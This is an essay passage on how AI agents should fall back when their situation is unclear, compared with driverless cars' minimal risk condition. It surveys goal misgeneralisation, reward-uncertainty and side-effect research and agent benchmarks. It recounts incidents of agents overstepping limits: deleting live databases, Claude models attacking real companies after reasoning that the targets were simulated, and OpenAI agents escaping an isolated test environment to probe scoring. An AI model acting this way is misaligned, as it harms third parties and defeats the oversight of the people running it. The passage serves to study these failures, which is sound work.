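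A monitor could check that both servers hold the same number of orders, but the numbers would still match if the new system shipped the dangerous orders. A monitor also can't easily tell what each of the agent's actions will do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites Trofimov and Novikov's census of 98,291 registered software tools, which found that labels are widespread but too coarse to show what calling a tool does.

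The person who could take over from the agent is a database administrator who is asleep. If the agent wakes her, she first has to reconstruct what it has done, whereas a tow-truck driver can move a stranded car without knowing why it stopped.

### Stop, undo, continue or ask

We can compare the agent's options using invented figures. It is 10 pm, and the administrator starts work at 6 am. The lock blocks 50 orders an hour, and each blocked order counts as 1 unit of harm. Finishing the move takes one hour and undoing it takes two. There is a probability $p$ that code 9 marks the dangerous orders, in which case releasing them does 2,000 units of harm.

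| Response | What happens | Average harm by 6 am |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The lock stays on all night | 400 |
| Undo | The agent restores and unlocks the old database | 100 |
| Continue | The agent finishes the move | 50 + 2,000*p* |
| Ask, with a reply in 10 minutes | The agent waits, then finishes or undoes the move | 58 or 108 |
| Ask, with no reply until morning | The lock stays on all night | 400 |

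Stopping is four times as harmful as undoing, and more harmful than continuing unless $p$ is above 17.5%. An agent that followed the car's rule of stopping when in doubt would therefore cause harm by doing nothing. A better plan is to send the administrator a question, wait a few minutes, and undo the move if she doesn't reply. Continuing without asking is less harmful than undoing only if $p$ is below 2.5%.

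But the agent cannot always undo its work. A database can usually cancel a group of recent changes together, but it cannot recall a parcel that left the warehouse because of one of them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* mentions a guard called POLAR that blocks hard-to-reverse actions, which helps if it can recognise them in advance. Agents may also fail to ask the user for clarification. In the same paper's tests of small models on tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions had learned to ask.

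Engineers could build a safe state for this job by making the lock expire after half an hour, leaving the old records untouched until morning, and putting an administrator on call. They would need different precautions for booking flights.

### When the goal is wrong as well

These comparisons assume that the agent has the same goal as the pharmacy, but an agent trained by reward can end up with a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Cars have this problem to a lesser extent. A robotaxi may misread a road or put its priorities in the wrong order, as Waymo's cars may have done at construction zones, but its developers write the destination into the system and can check it.

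Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a loss of skill. An agent that loses its skills in a new environment may get stuck or act at random. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts competently but appears to maximise some reward $R'$ instead of the intended reward $R$.

They demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and made its way past the obstacles to the end of the level.

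In another game, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A third agent had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, but its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

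The CoinRun agent's own estimates of future reward did not reveal its goal either. They were highest for positions beside the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. A monitor using those estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

The pharmacy's agent could have a similar fault. If its training tasks always ended with equal numbers of records on both servers, it may have learned to make the numbers match. If the new server rejected the 4,000 strange orders, the agent could reach that goal by deleting them from the old one. It might show no sign of confusion while doing this, so an anomaly detector might miss it.

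More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in random places in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. But in both cases the researchers already knew they had to vary the coin's position. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that received no reward information about the changed levels, though it kept learning in them. The pharmacy's agent has only one live database, and its first mistake could do harm.

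### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer can also leave something out of the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and as good evidence only about the surroundings the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that she expects to cross dirt and grass, but forgets that it might come across lava.

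Let $\phi$ list how much of each terrain a route crosses, so that a route's reward is $w^{\top}\phi$ for some list of weights $w$. Alice writes down the weights $\tilde w$, which lead the robot to cross terrain in the amounts $\tilde\phi$ in the training world. The probability that she really wants the weights $w$ is then

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{e^{\alpha\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

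Here $\alpha$ represents how good Alice is at designing rewards, and $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees her weights. $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over all the rewards she could have written. The training world contains no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever she writes, and the lava weight does not affect the fraction. Her reward therefore leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged.

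Suppose each step costs 1 unit. The direct route to the target takes six steps, two of them over lava, and the detour over dirt takes ten. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally compares −6 with −10 and drives into the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design might consider −50, 0 and +50 equally likely as the extra value of a lava square. Those values average zero, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would still take the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the route $\xi$ that does best under the worst plausible weights:

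$$\xi^{*}=\arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{w}\,w^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

The direct route now scores −106 in the worst case and the detour −10, so the robot goes round.

They tested this in simulated grid worlds in which lava covered 5% of the squares. Their robot entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally, even when its sensors had no category for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was likely to encounter at least one lava square labelled "target". Their robot had a harder inference to make because the labels are not a simple linear function of the sensor readings.

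The main objection, which the paper itself raises, is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. If the strange squares had been gold, it would still have taken the detour. The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to one another. If the reference is the robot's initial state, a very uncertain robot stays where it is, and the pharmacy's agent leaves the lock on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results using typical behaviour from training as the reference, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Their method therefore relies on someone choosing a sensible default.

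### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply similar caution to uncertainty about how the world works. Their agent has a set of world-models, each with a probability that it updates as it gains experience. It takes the most probable models until their total exceeds a chosen level $\beta$, and calls this set $\mathcal M_t^{\beta}$. It then follows the policy with the best value $V$ in the worst of those models, given its history $h_{<t}$:

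$$\pi_t^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h_{<t}).$$

The pharmacy's agent might assign a 60% probability to test orders, 30% to duplicates, 8% to dangerous orders and 2% to something else. Suppose continuing is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the first three cases, while undoing is worth 0.6 in each. With $\beta=0.85$, the agent considers only test orders and duplicates, so it continues. With $\beta=0.95$, it must also consider dangerous orders, where continuing is worth only 0.1, so it undoes the move.

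The agent can also let a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if even its best policy has a worst-case value of zero.

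Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

In this bound, $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial probability for the true world. The proof uses a second world that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero. $c_E$ is the second world's initial probability relative to that of the true world. Until $E$ happens, the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart from its observations, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the second world in its set and avoids $E$. Nobody has to describe $E$ in advance, whereas KnowNo's guarantee covers only situations like its calibration cases.

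The required pessimism can be extreme. If $c_E$ is 0.01 and $w(\mu)$ is 0.001, $\beta$ must be at least 0.9999999 to keep the chance of causing $E$ below 1%. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor choose every action for a long initial period would raise $w(\mu)$ in practice.

The proofs assume that the agent's models include both the true world and the mentor's policy, and that the agent's actual rewards never fall to zero. A program must also be able to check for $E$ within set limits on time and memory. The guarantee does not cover the mentor's own actions. It also assumes that the mentor responds whenever the agent defers, which fails if the mentor is an administrator who is asleep.

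The main objection is practical, since Cohen and Hutter concede that nobody can compute the agent's policy unless its set of models is very simple. Their performance results hold only in the limit, so they don't show how long the agent would depend on its mentor. The theory is best read as evidence that an agent can be cautious about disasters nobody has described to it and still be competent. In one toy case, a mentor flips a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, and the agent learns to take the larger reward more than half the time.

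### Penalties for side effects and the meaning of "nothing"

Designers can also discourage an agent from disturbing things that its task does not require it to touch. They subtract a penalty from the reward for each action:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $d$ measures how far the new state $s_{t+1}$ is from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines in small grid worlds and describes how each can go wrong.

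| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | How it misfires |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when it began | Takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | Rescues a vase from a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had done nothing at this step | Ignores damage that doing nothing would also have caused |

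An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state interferes with changes that other people make, because it is penalized for those too. An agent penalized for any difference from what would have happened without it puts a vase it has saved back on the conveyor belt, because the vase would have broken without it and the penalty continues while the vase is intact. Stepwise inaction avoids both problems by penalizing each change once, when the agent makes it. It can miss delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. To catch these, the agent has to simulate what would follow from its action and from doing nothing.

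Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced stepwise inaction together with a way of measuring side effects. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well it could still pursue goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the reward becomes

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

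Smashing a machine makes many goals harder to reach, so it incurs a large penalty. Disabling an off-switch makes many goals easier to reach, and this is penalized too because the penalty uses the absolute value of the change. Even with randomly generated auxiliary goals, the full method passed all five of the paper's grid-world tests. It failed two of them with the starting-state baseline and one with the plain inaction baseline. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, states that the method scales to complex environments.

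The main objection is that doing nothing never incurs a penalty under this rule. If the pharmacy's agent halts with the lock on, it is not penalized for the blocked orders, because they would also be blocked in the baseline. If it removes the lock, the change may count as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. The agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilt it anyway. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but admit that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Engineers can define it once for a car, but a general agent would need a new one for almost every job.

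*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a different reference point, which Kosoy proposed in 2021. It is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. This would work well for the pharmacy during office hours. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but it still measures impact against a baseline action that somebody has to choose. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) likewise traces the open problems with these penalties to basic design decisions.

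### Whether broad knowledge closes the gap

A general agent also has an advantage over narrow machines because its language model can draw on a wide range of explanations. The pharmacy's agent could search the old program's code for the number 9, or look up who last edited the strange orders. Unlike a driverless car, which cannot try a manoeuvre on a copy of the road, it could even finish the move on a disconnected copy and check which orders the new system tries to ship.

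If these checks took ten minutes, the blocked orders would cause about 8 units of harm. The checks might lower $p$ from 10% to 1%, and continuing would then be the best choice. The agent would not need a safe state, because it would understand its situation. FORTRESS gave a modest demonstration of this when it recognised the danger to a person on a ladder.

Broad training may help with goals too. If varying 2% of CoinRun's levels was enough to teach an agent to pursue the coin, training on thousands of different tasks may separate many intended goals from the features that happen to accompany them in training, without anyone planning it. Cohen and Hutter make a related, informal argument that a very pessimistic agent could do better than its human mentor. They think people very often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real on the evidence available to them, and that the agent could safely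 use those patterns.

These arguments support the claim that an agent will understand a situation more strongly than the claim that it will choose the right goal. An agent that has learned to make record counts match would use its knowledge of databases to do so. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can reach much worse states than an incompetent one.

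Recent models can still carry a habit from one setting into another where it does harm. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with and without notes it had written in earlier, harmless sessions. The notes raised its rate of unsafe actions in all four comparisons that tested how it acted on its own, even though its general knowledge was the same in both conditions.

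## What language-model agents do when their situation is unclear

The pharmacy's agent could have avoided most of the harm by noticing that it didn't know what code 9 meant, asking about it, and holding the orders until somebody answered. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often language models do each of these things. Some tests use single questions, and others use language-model agents, which act through software tools as the pharmacy's does.

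### Questions without an answer

A dog owner writes that the vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A good response asks for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models using a set of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked a necessary fact, some rested on a false premise, and some had no known answer. No model was consistently good at abstaining, or declining to give a definite answer, and larger models were hardly better than small ones.

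The team also compared two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning training improved accuracy but cut abstention by an average of 24%. The written working often included doubts, but the model still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

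*AbstentionBench* tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1, and asking a model a single question is a mild test. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot's user can read a wrong answer and discard it, but an agent's mistake may already have changed something outside the conversation.

### Acting first and noticing afterwards

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models as agents in 42 simulated software environments. They wrote their 263 tasks in pairs. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other a single change, such as a tool that stops working or two records that contradict each other, means it should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. An agent that ignored the content and acted with probability $q$ would pass $q(1-q)$ of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

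The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models got 80.6% of the "act" versions right but only 59.1% of the "abstain" versions. If the two skills were unrelated, the average pass rate would be about 48%, close to the actual figure, so being good at tasks doesn't seem to make models more restrained. Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs) and worst when the evidence conflicted (28%), which is probably the category closest to the pharmacy's strange orders.

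Agents often failed to stop in time. When asked to cancel and rebook a flight, seven models cancelled it before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 74% of failures where the warning appeared only during the task, the agent had already received the warning from a tool and carried on. Agents refused about as often in tasks where an action would change something (63%) as in tasks that only called for information (62%). Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a simulated bank account and failed only because the balance was too low.

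From one generation to the next, Claude and Gemini models got better at abstaining, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. The newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, already have successors.

### When nobody has stated the limits

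In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions for 48 computer tasks by making parts of them vague or removing them. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that pass information to a model and carry out its tool calls), for a total of 20,160 runs.

| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Both |
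|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear wording of the limits | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any statement of the limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row looks worse than it is, because the agents were scored on rules that nobody had shown them. The row above is a fairer test, because those agents had some indication of a restriction, though they could not be sure what it covered. They finished almost as often as with full instructions, but broke the restriction in more than half of the runs.

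Agents got no replies to their questions in this test, so an agent that sensibly asked what the goal was would usually fail to finish. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by assigning every run in which the agent asked a question the average result of the same agent with full instructions. The success rate with a missing goal would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%. With missing limits, it would rise to only 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about limits.

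GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, was one of the two best models when instructions were complete but ranked fourth of five when they were incomplete. The choice of harness affected how often agents asked questions more than the choice of model did. Agents run in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other harnesses. Developers can therefore change this behaviour without waiting for a new model.

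A vague instruction can also lead an agent to act on the wrong object. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test copy of a system deleted the company's live database and its backups. The researchers wrote 69 maintenance tasks based on real incidents, faults and tools, and worded each in 32 ways, from precise to very vague. A request might name a file exactly or mention only "the old one".

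Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of agent and model. The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, though the paper's abstract gives the same range for all runs. They were hardly less likely to act when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system. The researchers had switched off confirmation prompts, so the figures describe the agents' own judgement and not a normal installation in which a person approves each step.

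### Asking the right question

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gives agents 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five missing facts. Most of these gaps become apparent only once the agent has started work. The agent can send questions to a simulated colleague, which supplies the missing fact if the question is about a gap and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

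When given all the facts, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. On the programming tasks, their success rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

This collapse overstates how badly the agents asked questions, because missing a single gap was enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on databases, asked fairly often and filled 61% of the gaps. If it filled each gap independently, it would have about a 14% chance ($0.61^4$) of filling all four in a typical task, and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Its actual pass rate was 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex had a more basic problem, since it filled only 14% of the gaps.

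In the same test, between 43% and 74% of the agents' questions were irrelevant, depending on the model and the type of task. On programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked almost three irrelevant questions for every relevant one. Some of these may have been reasonable questions about details the testers had not listed as missing, so the true share of irrelevant questions could be lower.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask. It gained 0.3 points for each useful question and lost 0.1 for each useless one, plus a reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Ignoring that final reward, a question with probability $p$ of being useful is worth asking when

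$$0.3p>0.1(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>0.25 .$$

The trained model found more gaps, solved more tasks, and asked a smaller share of useless questions. Training on databases also helped with programming, and vice versa. This is the best evidence that agents can learn when to ask, although the testers had designed all the kinds of gaps. The 25% threshold came from the rewards the designers chose, so a company that valued its staff's time more would need a higher threshold.

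### Mistaking the real world for a test

An agent can also misjudge whether its surroundings are real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment.

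Anthropic found that a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed after OpenAI disclosed a similar case in July 2026. The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them and reported that neither had noticed the break-ins.

| | Opus 4.7 (4 runs) | Mythos 5 (1 run) | Internal research model (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it took the target to be | The fictional company, which shared a name with a real one | A simulated public software registry | Simulated machines in the exercise |
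| Evidence against this | Signs of a live system, which its written reasoning acknowledged | Publishing required it to open accounts with outside services | The machine's cloud account had no connection to the exercise |
| What it did next | Continued in all four runs | Persuaded itself that everything was simulated, and continued | Stopped, after it had already broken in |

Anthropic's account does not mention any model asking a person. The first mistake was understandable in all three cases, because the instructions misdescribed the situation and realistic details are normal in such exercises. The cases differ in what happened once the evidence no longer matched that description.

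The evidence suggests that the research model simply mistook real machines for part of the exercise. It stopped after finding evidence that they were real, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one.

Mythos 5 also misread its situation, but it had considered the right answer and rejected it for poor reasons. Early in the run, it reasoned that if the internet were real, publishing its malicious software would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems displayed a date in 2026. A real computer would have displayed the same date, so the date wasn't evidence either way. When outside systems began installing the software, it explained them away as scripted parts of the exercise.

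Under the stopping rule for cars, Mythos 5 should have continued only if it was at least 99.9% sure that its target wasn't real, assuming that attacking a real company is 1,000 times as bad as abandoning an exercise. Being 99% sure that it was in a simulation would not have been enough. Anthropic judged that the model's efforts fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

Opus 4.7 is the hardest case to explain as a misreading. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and kept attacking it. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In its general analysis, Anthropic gives this explanation for every run that continued, but its description of the incident supports it for only two. The evidence shows that the model knowingly continued to attack a real system, but shows less clearly that it knowingly exceeded its task, because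 the instructions set no limits on where to look for the secret. The agents in *AM-Bench* also had a goal but no stated boundary.

Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That describes how the incidents began fairly well, but it is less accurate for the four runs that continued after the model recognised the truth. The account also relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not fully show why they acted as they did. Only the newest of the three models stopped, which is consistent with newer models doing better, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

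The OpenAI case that prompted the review looks less like a misreading. Its agents broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This suggests they were exceeding the task, although an agent might conceivably have taken the isolation for another part of the puzzle. In September, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

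### What developers specify

Anthropic already had a rule that covered this kind of mistake. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it asks them to take special care before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. It also asks them to pause for a person's confirmation before destructive actions. Because waiting can delay long tasks, they should look for ways to keep working in the meantime, such as by making reversible choices. OpenAI similarly instructs models in its Model Spec to check with the user before steps with important side effects that the user may not expect. The Mythos 5 run took place after Anthropic published its rule, so a written rule does not ensure that a model follows it.

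Products add controls that depend less on the model's judgement. Ji and colleagues describe coding agents whose settings range from asking a person to confirm every action to running without any confirmation. They cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts, which Anthropic used to justify a more automatic mode. Some users may have checked the action before approving it, so the figure does not show that 93% of the prompts were needless. But people who approve nearly all prompts will probably stop reading them.

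A developer can reduce the number of prompts by reserving them for steps that are hard to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4, by how recoverable they are, and proposes that agents ask a person about the last three by default. An action's class depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action. For example, restoring a file from a saved copy may erase a colleague's later work. The paper also notes that an action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. This is an independent proposal, not a major developer's rule.

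*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond when users falsely accuse them of mistakes. The agents often damaged correct work in response. A gate was added to block irreversible steps until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the gate cut the rate of overcorrection from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written instruction to find evidence first did nearly as well, at 13.2%. Both measures also made agents less likely to confess to mistakes they hadn't made, and the instruction reduced these false confessions more than the gate did.

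### Measured against a minimal risk condition

A gate before irreversible steps is the closest equivalent agents have to a car's minimal risk condition, but the two differ in almost every way.

| | Driverless car | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the fallback | A fault, or leaving the operational design domain | The model's own doubt, or a gate on certain actions |
| Where it ends | A stable stop, preferably out of traffic | The next action does not happen, and earlier ones remain in force |
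| How a monitor confirms it | Speed and position | A log of tool calls, which may not show their effects |
| How long it can last | Until a recovery crew comes, if the place is safe | Depends on the task, as with the pharmacy's locked database |
| Who resumes control | Staff who can move the car without knowing why it stopped | Someone who must first work out what the agent has done |
| Who sets the rules | International standards and regulators | Mostly each developer or customer |

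The second row shows the most important difference. A car's fallback specifies the state the car should reach, while a gate only blocks the agent's next step. If a gate stops an agent after it cancels a flight but before it pays for another, the agent has obeyed every rule but the traveller has no seat. To avoid this, the agent would have to check all the steps before taking the first, find a new flight, and keep the old booking until the new one was certain. Developers could require agents to plan whole sequences this way, but they would need to know which actions belong together.

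One advantage an agent has over a car is that it can often wait a few minutes without danger, provided it has not yet locked, cancelled or sent anything. It can also choose its stopping point before it begins, whereas a car on a freeway has to find a safe place after the alarm. Early questions are therefore much less disruptive than late ones, but most of the gaps in *HiL-Bench* appeared only after work had started, which makes asking early difficult. Gates also need people to answer them, and a company with thousands of agents could easily run short of staff, as Waymo did in the blackout.

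Limits on tools avoid both problems because they don't depend on the model's judgement or a person's reply. After the Anthropic incidents, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck told SC Media that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control" (*Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*). He recommended networks that block every outside connection unless someone has allowed it. Such a network would have kept all three Claude models from reaching outside systems, whatever they believed about those systems. This suits a test that should never reach the internet, but the agent that books flights has to connect to real airlines, and a network that allows those connections won't stop a disastrous booking.
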